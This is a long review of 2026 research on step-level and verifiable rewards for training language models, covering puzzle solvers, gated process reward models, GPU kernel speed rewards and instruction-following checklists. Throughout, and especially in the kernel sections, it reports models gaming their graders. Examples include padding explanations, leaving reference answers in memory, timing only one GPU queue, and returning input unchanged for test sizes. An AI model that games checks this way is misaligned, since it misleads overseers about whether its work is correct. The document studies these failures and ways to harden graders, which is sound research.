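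## Checking every step in puzzles and reasoning tasks

When a checker examines only the final result, a critic has to estimate which actions helped. In some puzzles, an exact solver can score every move instead. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on these scores, and it played better than a model rewarded only for winning. Training with an inaccurate solver, however, left the model worse than before. Most tasks have no solver for single steps, so developers use learned step scorers. Models exploit these scorers easily unless the final check limits how much the step scores count.

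### One move in each game

The method checks each action with the solver. In the revised version of the paper, an action the solver accepts earns 1, any other legal action earns 0, and an illegal or unreadable action earns −1.

In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. The solver uses breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of one move, then two, and so on until it finds a shortest solution. Suppose the worker, a box, an empty square and the target lie in a row from left to right. Two pushes to the right finish the puzzle, so moving right earns 1. A harmless step in another direction earns 0 because it makes the solution longer. Pushing a box into a corner away from its target makes the puzzle unsolvable, because the box can never leave the corner, but it earns the same 0 as the harmless step.

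Each Sudoku puzzle has exactly one solution, and a digit earns a reward of 1 if it matches that solution. In one example puzzle, the top row already contains 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the middle block of the top three rows contains 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The block's blank cell in the top row must therefore be 7, so entering 7 earns the reward. Based on the top three rows alone, the cell below it could be 1 or 2, but only one is correct. A lucky guess earns full reward because the solver checks only the digit.

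The Minesweeper board has 25 squares and five mines. When the player reveals a safe square, it shows how many neighbouring squares hold mines. The solver lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and computes the probability of a mine in each hidden square. Revealing a square earns 1 if no other hidden square is safer. Flagging a square earns 1 if it certainly holds a mine.

Suppose the only revealed square is a corner that shows 1. One of its three neighbours holds a mine, and the other four mines are among the remaining 21 squares, so there are 3 × 5,985 = 17,955 possible arrangements. Each neighbour has a mine with probability 1/3, and each distant square with probability 4/21, or about 0.19. Revealing a distant square earns a reward of 1 even if it holds a mine, and revealing a neighbour earns 0 even if it is safe, so luck does not affect the reward as it does in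 Sudoku. However, the safest square is not always the best choice, because a slightly riskier one may provide more useful information.

### Turning move scores into advantages

At each position, the training software samples four candidate moves and subtracts their average reward from each move's reward. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25 and the differences are 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The software then rescales the differences across the whole batch. To reach the next position, it randomly picks one of the highest-scoring moves and plays it.

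The original version compared moves that different rollouts made on the same turn. By the tenth turn, one rollout might face an easy choice and another a hard one, so the baseline mixed positions of different difficulty. Comparing moves from the same position avoids this. But continuing with the best of four candidates leads to fewer bad positions in training, so the model may get little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

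Each move receives credit only for its own score, so the model cannot gain reward by going in circles as the bicycle rider did. But unlike potential-based shaping, the method works only if the solver accepts the right moves.

The solvers run quickly. The Sokoban search takes about 1.1 seconds per training update, and the Sudoku and Minesweeper solvers take less than 3 milliseconds.

### Results in the games and elsewhere

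The original experiments used tic-tac-toe, which the revision replaced with Sokoban. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 updates in each game and compared three rewards. The first is given only for winning or completing the game. The second scores a move by how much it changes the chance of success, estimated from 100 quick continuations played from each position. It follows the idea of VinePPO, an algorithm Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2025. The third uses the solver's verdicts.

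| Reward | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved | Tic-tac-toe, playing first | Tic-tac-toe, playing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.9% | 0.8% | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 48.4% | 3.9% | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Sampled continuations | 34.7% | 2.3% | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Solver's verdicts | 56.3% | 10.4% | −0.09 | −0.11 |

The tic-tac-toe figures are average results against a strong opponent, where 0 is the best possible score. Training with the solver's verdicts gave the best result in every column, but outcome-only training achieved most of the gain in Sudoku.

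Sampled continuations did worse than the outcome reward in Sudoku, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to noise. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from 100 continuations has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 7. The effect of a single correct digit can easily be smaller than that error.

Step rewards help because success requires many correct moves. Each Sudoku puzzle has 40 blanks. A model that fills each blank correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, solves 13% of the puzzles; at 90%, it solves 1.5%. Yuan and colleagues analyze a simplified training setup with T moves, each correct with probability p. They show that the signal from outcome rewards scales as T × p^T, while the signal from step rewards scales as T.

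The trained models also improved slightly on tasks outside the games. The untrained model averaged 60.9% on seven reasoning benchmarks. Training on the solver's verdicts raised the average to between 62.2% and 62.6%, depending on the game, compared with 61.2% to 61.5% for outcome-only training. The largest gain was on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where Sudoku training raised the score from 43.1% to 50.2%. Many of the other gains were small. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, an increase from 30.0% to 33.3% means one more problem solved. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Sudoku training raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.2%.

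Yuan and colleagues measured uncertainty by testing the same trained models repeatedly, so their error ranges do not cover variation between training runs. In the revised experiments, the two methods also used different amounts of computation after the first move.

### When the solver is wrong

Suppose an imperfect solver disagrees with an exact one on a share ε of the policy's moves. For a simplified version of training with rewards of 0 and 1, Yuan and colleagues prove that

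‖ĝ − g*‖ ≤ Gε

Here ĝ is the gradient from the imperfect solver, g* is the exact gradient, and G is an upper limit on the size of the log-probability gradient for one move. A disagreement about a move changes its reward by 1, so it shifts the gradient by at most G. Averaging over all moves gives the bound.

The bound limits the error in an update, but it does not predict how well the trained model will play, which also depends on the kind of error. If a checker reverses each verdict at random with probability ε, a right move earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so right moves still earn more if ε is below one half. A weak solver used as the checker may instead make the same mistake every time a position comes up, and training then reinforces the bad move.

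The tic-tac-toe solver estimates the value of moves by simulating games, so Yuan and colleagues could weaken it by running fewer simulations.

| Simulations per move | Playing first | Playing second | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.31 | −0.35 | 60.9% |
| 100 | −0.48 | −0.52 | 58.5% |
| 1,000 | −0.13 | −0.15 | 61.9% |
| 10,000 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 62.2% |

With 100 simulations, training made the model worse at tic-tac-toe and lowered its score on all seven benchmarks. Raising the number of simulations from 1,000 to 10,000 brought only a small further gain, so an imperfect solver can still be useful.

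### Rewarding only new deductions

Another difficulty with written reasoning is that a model can earn step credit by repeating true statements. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SPRING, a method for logic puzzles. The model writes each deduction in plain language and as a formula. Z3, a solver that can decide whether a set of logical statements is consistent, then checks the formula.

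A deduction counts as new if it follows from the clues but not from the deductions already accepted. If the clues place the dog in the second house, the model gets credit for stating this once, but not for rewording it. It also gets no credit for a statement that follows from the general rules, such as "every house has an owner."

The reward combines these checks with the final answer:

base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × correct

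process = 0.40 × new + 0.30 × consistent − 0.15 × contradictory

R = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × correct) × process

The "consistent" term rewards deductions compatible with the final answer. A soft gate halves the process credit when the answer is wrong. If every term ranges from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with the best possible process score earns 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, while a correct answer in the right format with a process score of 0 earns 0.85. Without the gate, the wrong answer would earn 0.95, more than the correct one.

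On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people and objects to houses, SPRING raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking to 73.7%, compared with 67.3% for the better of two outcome-only runs. Removing the reward for new deductions lowered SPRING's accuracy to 61.4%, and the average length of failed attempts grew from 9 steps to 49. Removing the penalty for contradictions as well raised accuracy to 66.1%. Ali and colleagues suggest that the penalty alone gave the model too little positive guidance.

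Z3 works from the model's own translation of the clues, so a mistranslated clue can make a false deduction appear valid. SPRING reduces this risk by withholding process credit when the translated clues do not lead to a unique answer.

### Gating a learned step scorer

Developers usually have no exact solver to check the steps of a mathematical solution written in prose, so they use a process reward model, a network trained to score reasoning steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using only such scores. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer, the model reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to 0%. It had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This worked because the scorer checks for mistakes, and that sentence contains none. *Unsupervised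 Process Reward Models* (2026) also describes high rewards for empty or nonsensical answers.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use the same scorer but restrict when it can influence training. Their method makes three design choices.

1. **A gate.** If some rollouts in a group pass the final check and others fail, training uses ordinary GRPO. The step scorer takes over only when every rollout fails.
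2. **Credit for later steps.** As in *DeepSeekMath*, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, but VeriGate adds up the scores before normalising them.
3. **Comparison across steps.** The algorithm subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step receives the resulting advantage.

A small example shows why the gate matters. One rollout solves a problem in three steps, each with a score of 0.9. Another gives a wrong answer after six plausible steps, each with a score of 0.7. Without the gate, the method would produce these values:

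| Step | Correct solution: sum | Advantage | Wrong solution: sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.39 | 3.5 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −1.20 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| 4 | | | 2.1 | −0.12 |
| 5 | | | 1.4 | −0.75 |
| 6 | | | 0.7 | −1.38 |

The wrong solution scores lower at every step, but its sums are larger because it is longer. Its first three steps become more likely, while the step that completes the correct solution becomes less likely. With the gate, the final check gives the correct solution a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, so every token has an advantage of 1 in the correct solution and −1 in the wrong one.

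The gate cannot prevent the same preference for length if all the rollouts are wrong. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum leaves the advantages unchanged. But a scorer that overrates every step by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the first sum of a six-step solution and 0.3 to that of a three-step solution. In their experiments with ungated scores, wrong answers that the scorer rated highly tended to have more words and steps than those it rated poorly.

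The table gives the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks. "Whole-solution score" means a single reward equal to the product of the step scores.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answer only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Whole-solution score, no gate | 10.0% |
| Whole-solution score, with gate | 26.7% |
| Step scores, no gate | 21.7% |
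| Step scores, with gate, no credit for later steps | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both kinds of step credit did worse than ordinary GRPO, but adding it made both do better than GRPO. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on the smaller model and by 1.6 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements. For the larger model, solving one more AIME problem counts as an improvement of about 50%.

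The learned scorer still has considerable influence. The smaller model failed in every rollout on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before training, and still did so on 39.9% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. In a separate test, a second scorer gave VeriGate's solutions an average of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for those of a model trained on ungated whole-solution scores. The higher score did not come with more correct answers, as both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly.

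### Seven ways to degrade an exact checker

With a learned scorer, researchers cannot easily measure the gap between the reward and sound reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task that makes this gap measurable. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten properties, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model sees the request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

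There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason, a set of properties that fixes the decision whatever the others are and from which none can be dropped. Precision is the share of cited properties that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is the largest share of any single reason that the explanation covers. The true score is

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

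minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

The researchers then degraded the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version, while the exact checker recorded the true score. They also audited the checkers without the trained model, by generating explanations with known citations for 60 requests. These explanations were of six types: faithful, partial, padded with every property, limited to the decision, wrong about the decision, or citing only irrelevant properties. The selection error is the probability that a checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The average bias is positive if the checker overrates explanations.

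| What the checker does | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores exactly | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough to fix the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each property 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each property 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
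| Misreads each property 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related properties | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Has a language model identify the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The starting score was 0.731. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two training runs. Only the second and third checkers led to hacking, because neither penalises irrelevant citations. With the second checker, the average number of cited properties rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation cited eight properties, but only three were relevant. Its precision was 0.375 and its true score was 0.55, but the faulty checker gave it full marks.

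When the checker scored only the decision, the model soon had almost nothing left to learn from. In most groups, every rollout named the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. The model's explanations did not improve because the reward did not depend on the reasons it gave.

The noisy checker misread each of the ten properties 15% of the time, so it misread at least one property in about 80% of explanations. Training with it lowered the true score without padding the explanations. The last three checkers in the table did little harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were wrong.

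The audit showed which checkers misranked explanations and the direction of their bias. Predicting that the outcome reward would stall also required a short training run to see how often all the rewards in a group were equal. Arunkumar and colleagues computed the selection errors in the table after the first set of runs, so those runs do not test the audit's predictions. They then repeated the experiment with other software and models. The checker that rewarded citing enough properties lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs.

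An average score can hide the padding. The researchers tested six models on 80 requests under five real rule sets that they had kept out of training. The model that had learned to pad had the highest average F₁, at 0.779, while the two models trained with the exact checker scored 0.740 and 0.745. These differences in F₁ were within the margin of error. The padding was visible in the separate figures for recall, which was 0.965, and precision, which was 0.702. When a rule set has few properties, citing all of them carries little penalty in F₁. If two of three properties matter, citing all three gives an F₁ of 0.80, while citing only one of the relevant two gives 0.67.

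### Tasks without a solver

Unlike most tasks, the games, logic puzzles and access rules have a solver that can find the right step or check whether a step is right. A Sudoku solver can finish the puzzle itself, so training a language model on its verdicts is useful mainly if the skill carries over to other tasks. In programming, unit tests can check whether a program works, but they cannot identify the right edit to an unfinished one.

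In the revised version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues try a substitute on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is given the hidden details of each task and proposes three actions at every point. The model in training receives a reward of 1 if its action matches any of the three and 0 for any other valid action, even if it would also have solved the customer's problem. The researchers trained only on tasks that the stronger model had solved in all four attempts, which left 27 airline and 61 retail tasks.

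## Rewarding speed in GPU code

The rewards described so far all have a maximum, but a reward for speed may not. A program measured at twice the speed of a reference earns 2, and one measured at 100 times the speed earns 100. In 2025 and 2026, several teams used such rewards to train models to write code for GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems. The models learned to write faster code, but also to make slow code look fast. In the clearest comparison, a reward with a few fixed speed targets worked much better than rewarding the measured speedup directly.

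### How a kernel is graded

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, where thousands of threads apply it to different pieces of data at once. Most AI developers call ready-made kernels through the PyTorch library. In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch launches a separate kernel for each operation and writes every intermediate result to memory. A programmer can often make the code run faster by fusing several operations into one kernel, usually written in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, fuses some operations automatically.

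The standard benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each comes with a PyTorch reference. The grader runs the reference and the new kernel on five random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance. It then times both. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, averaged ten timed runs after three warm-up runs. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time.

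Timing is noisy because the same kernel can take longer when other work shares the GPU or when its data is not yet in the cache. Speed is even harder to compare on short tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide any difference in quality. The benchmark's developers enlarged the inputs, which raised the running time of one task, applying ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

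### Three reward formulas

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B on 180 KernelBench tasks. The resulting model, Kevin-32B, received 0 for a wrong kernel and otherwise

S = 0.3 + T_reference / T_kernel

The speedup term has no cap. Raising the 0.3 to 1 made the model concentrate on correctness and neglect speed, while removing it made the reward level off. When the researchers also rewarded code that merely compiled or ran, the model over-optimised for those steps.

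During training, the model makes four attempts at each task and sees the test results after each one. An attempt's reward includes the scores of later attempts, discounted by 0.4 per turn:

R_t = S_t + 0.4 S_(t+1) + 0.4² S_(t+2) + …

Suppose the first and third attempts fail, the second runs as fast as the reference, and the fourth runs twice as fast. The scores are 0, 1.3, 0 and 2.3, and the rewards are 0.67, 1.67, 0.92 and 2.30. The failed first attempt still gets a reward because a working kernel followed it.

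In testing, the model made 16 series of eight attempts at each task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel. The share of tasks solved rose from 56% to 82%, and the mean speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10, with unsolved tasks counted as 0. A model trained on single attempts also solved 82%, but its mean speedup was 0.85. These figures depend heavily on choosing the best of 128 kernels. Averaged over the 16 series, Kevin-32B's speedup was 0.40.

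Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, also reward the speedup, but they measure it repeatedly and then smooth it:

r_smooth = clip((r − μ) / σ, −1.5, 1.5)

Here r is the median of seven averages, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward distribution. The researchers justify the limit of 1.5 on the grounds that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but the formula applies the limit to standard deviations. The prompt includes earlier kernels with their speedups. Unlike in Kevin, those earlier kernels receive no reward for contributing to a later one.

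Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, replaced the speedup with fixed targets:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | −1 |
| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch | 1 |
| More than 5% faster than eager PyTorch | 2 |
| More than 5% faster than both eager PyTorch and torch.compile | 3 |

The agent can take up to 150 turns in training and receives one reward at the end. As with T1, a critic estimates which steps helped.

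The researchers compared this reward with one equal to the raw speedup over torch.compile. With raw speedups, 60.4% of tasks ended with a kernel faster than torch.compile's, and the geometric mean speedup was 1.25. With fixed targets, the figures were 96.8% and 2.11. The share of correct solutions was similar, at 96.8% and 98.8%. Counting the tasks that beat torch.compile favours the fixed targets, because they reward almost exactly that, but using the geometric mean speedup does not. The comparison does not show whether a simple cap on the speedup would have done as well.

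### One false result in a group

This example shows how a bad measurement affects advantages under GRPO. In a group of six kernels, one is wrong and the others run at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 1 times the reference's speed. The grader mistakenly measures the last one at 100 times the reference's speed. The table shows each kernel's advantage, using Kevin's score in the first three columns and CUDA Agent's targets in the fourth. In this example, torch.compile is 1.6 times as fast as eager PyTorch.

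| Kernel | Accurate timing | False 100× | False 100×, speedup capped at 3 | False 100×, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1.72 | −0.48 | −1.50 | −1.81 |
| 0.5× | −0.62 | −0.46 | −0.74 | −0.36 |
| 1× | 0.07 | −0.45 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| 1.5× | 0.76 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2× | 1.44 | −0.42 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 1×, measured at 100× | 0.07 | 2.24 | 1.62 | 1.08 |

Without a cap, training discourages the kernel that really doubled the speed almost as strongly as the one that gave a wrong answer. With a cap, the false result still gets the largest advantage, but the others return to a sensible order. With fixed targets, the false result only ties with the best real one. CUDA Agent uses PPO, so the last column only illustrates the scale of its rewards.

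The effect of CUDA-L1's smoothing depends on where μ and σ come from. If they come from earlier, accurate results, the clip works much like a cap. If they come from the same six kernels, the false result is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the clip lowers it to 1.5. But GRPO then normalises the group again, which raises the false result's advantage back to 2.24.

Other developers chose different caps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, cap the speedup counted in the reward at 3, partly because larger real gains were uncommon. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.375(log₂ s)² for a speedup s, capped at 1.5, which a kernel reaches at a fourfold speedup. The exact cap made little difference in its experiments.

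A cap also withholds reward for real improvements. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the reference code performs a full matrix multiplication even though most of the diagonal matrix's entries are zero. CUDA-L1 produced code that scaled the rows directly and ran 64 times as fast.

### Playing it safe

All of these schemes reward speed only if the kernel is correct, much as some step rewards depend on the final answer. This can discourage risky optimisations. Suppose a model can safely match the reference's speed or try a rewrite that would be 20% faster but might fail. Under Kevin's formula, the safe kernel scores 1.3 and the faster one 1.5, so the rewrite scores higher on average only if it works more than 87% of the time. Under CUDA Agent's targets, that threshold falls to 50% if the faster kernel also beats torch.compile by more than 5%.

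Liu and colleagues observed this kind of caution in models that wrote kernels in Triton, a GPU language similar to Python. Their basic reward is 1 plus the capped speedup, which puts the threshold in the same example at 91%. The share of kernels faster than the reference kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. In one case, the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left all the heavy computation to PyTorch.

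The researchers therefore added to the reward the fraction of total GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, and discarded many training samples where it was low. A kernel that covers only a minor operation gains almost nothing from the new term, while one fused kernel gained 0.86. After these changes, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a 1.2-fold speedup in 20.0% of its attempts at KernelBench's operator sequences, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning. The method also credits early attempts for later scores, as Kevin does, but without discounting. When the researchers removed that credit, first attempts became substantially worse.

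### Speedups that were not real

The best-known false speedups came from a search system, not from training. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite kernels repeatedly and kept the fastest. The company reported a median speedup of 1.52-fold on 186 tasks and gains of at least 50-fold on some operations. Outside programmers then tested the kernels. According to a post that Dai and colleagues cite, one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was three times slower than the reference.

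Sakana issued a correction within days. According to the correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the system had found a memory exploit that "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness" in a number of cases. In the longer text in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana apologizes and acknowledges that the system had also exploited some of the benchmark's tasks.

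Later projects had similar problems. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of reward hacking, including kernels that the program never calls and kernels whose output it ignores. In each case below, the grader measured something other than what the developers wanted.

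| What the grader measured | What the developers wanted | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| An answer left in memory by the reference | An answer computed by the new kernel | KernelBench's original grader, according to Baronio and colleagues |
| Work in one of the GPU's queues | All the work | 82 of 250 kernels in an early version of CUDA-L1 |
| The time to return a placeholder | The time to finish the calculation | CUDA-L1 |
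| The time to retrieve a saved result | The time to compute a new one | 67 submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* |
| A smaller problem | The problem as specified | CUDA-L1 |
| Less precise arithmetic | Arithmetic at the required precision | 259 submissions to *SOL-ExecBench* |
| PyTorch's own operations | A new kernel | Kevin and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* |

The queue exploit gave CUDA-L1 an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. Copying PyTorch's operations produces no false speedup, but it still earns a reward of 1.3 under Kevin's formula. If the other 15 kernels in a group of 16 are wrong, the copy has an advantage of 3.87. Baronio and colleagues often saw this copying with a 7-billion-parameter model that could rarely write a correct kernel, which is one reason they switched to a stronger model.

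### Hardening the graders

Some repairs were simple once researchers knew the problem. Baronio and colleagues ran the new kernel before the reference, so that the reference's answer was not yet in memory. They also gave a reward of 0 to any code that contained PyTorch's ready-made functions or certain words associated with known tricks. Li, Wang and colleagues made the timer wait for every queue to finish and checked that the output was a real, fully computed result. Dai and colleagues used file permissions to stop the agent from changing the test scripts.

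Rules that check a program's text can miss new tricks, so Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran and treated a program as incorrect if it launched none. Training without this check stopped improving after about 50 steps. The share of hacked kernels on the operator sequences fell from about 20% to 3% as the 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check.

Graders can also look for results that are implausibly fast. When a result causes a sudden jump in reward, CUDA-L1 sends it to a second model, along with the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks. *MusaCoder* (2026) counts abnormal speedups as failures. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing the measured time with the shortest time the hardware could achieve. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second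 in 16-bit format, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. The limit must be based on the work the task actually requires, or it would also reject CUDA-L1's legitimate shortcut for diagonal matrices.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs the kernel in software that serves a language model, then measures how quickly the whole system produces text. The timing program runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot reach.

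### What remained of the gains

Sakana's researchers revised their work in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their system's average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13-fold, but it fell to 1.49-fold when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speedups had been between 50-fold and 120-fold.

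After its repairs, CUDA-L1 reported a mean speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x, so a minority of very large gains raised the mean. Its code was faster than the reference on 226 of the 250 tasks. Dai and colleagues object that CUDA-L1 was trained and tested on the same tasks. They trained CUDA Agent on 6,000 other tasks and removed any that closely resembled KernelBench tasks.

The reference can also be too slow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned on TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication with slightly less precise arithmetic, and added hidden test inputs. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven general-purpose models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On operator sequences, the faster reference alone lowered its speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only a little further, to 0.85. The researchers did not retest Kevin-32B, CUDA-L1 or CUDA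 Agent, but they expect that many published results would change substantially.

Despite the drop, models can still beat a well-configured reference. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 1.63 on operator sequences in a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. By November 2026, *CompoundingKernel* (2026) had produced kernels 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile's, as a geometric mean over 235 problems.

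### A small correctness check and a large clock

Most of the grading effort in these projects goes into timing and preventing exploits. CUDA Agent checks correctness on KernelBench's usual five inputs. It runs tests and timing on a pool of 128 GPUs and gives each job exclusive use of its hardware. Each update uses 1,024 attempts, or eight per GPU, and each attempt may request several tests.

CUDA-L1 raises the number of inputs used to check correctness to 1,000. It also times each kernel for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU, so a group of eight would take four GPU-hours. During those 30 minutes, it runs the kernel and the reference in random order, between tens of thousands and a million times each. It then divides the measurements into seven buckets, discards the result if the bucket averages vary too much, and rounds the speedup towards 1. If the speedup is above 3 or more than twice the previous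 record, it repeats the measurement on another GPU and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

Adding more inputs does not always make a correctness check stronger. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the size used in the test. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the answer was always right, and the kernel appeared to run 374 times as fast as the reference. It would also have passed with 1,000 such inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues caught it by reversing the signs of the inputs.

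## Checklists of requirements

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, but developers can split them into small requirements, such as a word limit, a required phrase or a fact to include. A rule or an AI judge checks each requirement, and the reward is usually the share of requirements the answer meets. In several 2026 studies, such rewards made models better at following instructions, but also taught them to meet easy requirements while neglecting the request itself. A more accurate judge reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, and in one medical study, changing the weight of each requirement did not help.

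### Instructions that code can check

A program can easily check whether an answer stays under 100 words, includes a given phrase or ends every sentence with an emoji. The benchmark IFBench adds constraints like these to ordinary requests, and developers can use the same checks for training. The reward is then the fraction of constraints the answer meets, like a pass rate on unit tests, regardless of whether the answer deals with the request.

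*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models sometimes satisfy a prompt's constraint and do little else. Given one request without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation, which three AI judges rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That answer passed the check but averaged 2.00 from the judges.

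To see whether training makes this worse, the researchers compared published versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models. The earlier version of each model had completed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The later version had also gone through reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave lower-rated answers. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the constraint reward caused the decline.

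Yoon and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, using either the constraint reward alone or a corrected version called CALIF. The table gives averages over the five configurations.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward | 44.9% | 2.96 |
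| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. After training on the constraint reward, a model answered with the single word "config". Another prompt asked for definitions of four musical terms, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The model listed the terms without defining them. Constraints can make a good answer harder to write, but these two did not rule one out. On the musical terms prompt, the CALIF model used the marker and defined all four terms.

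CALIF is based on Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every answer. The constraint checks stand in for the first term on the right, but the ordinary reward omits the second, which measures how likely the answer is given the request alone. To supply it, Yoon and colleagues tried adding a bonus for likelihood, as estimated by the model from before training. The smallest model, on which they tested this, learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

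CALIF instead rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The software then computes how likely each answer is, per token, given only the request without the constraints. The constrained answer normally sets the lower limit and the unconstrained one the upper limit. During training, an answer within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer below the range keeps its ordinary reward, and an answer above it gets 0.

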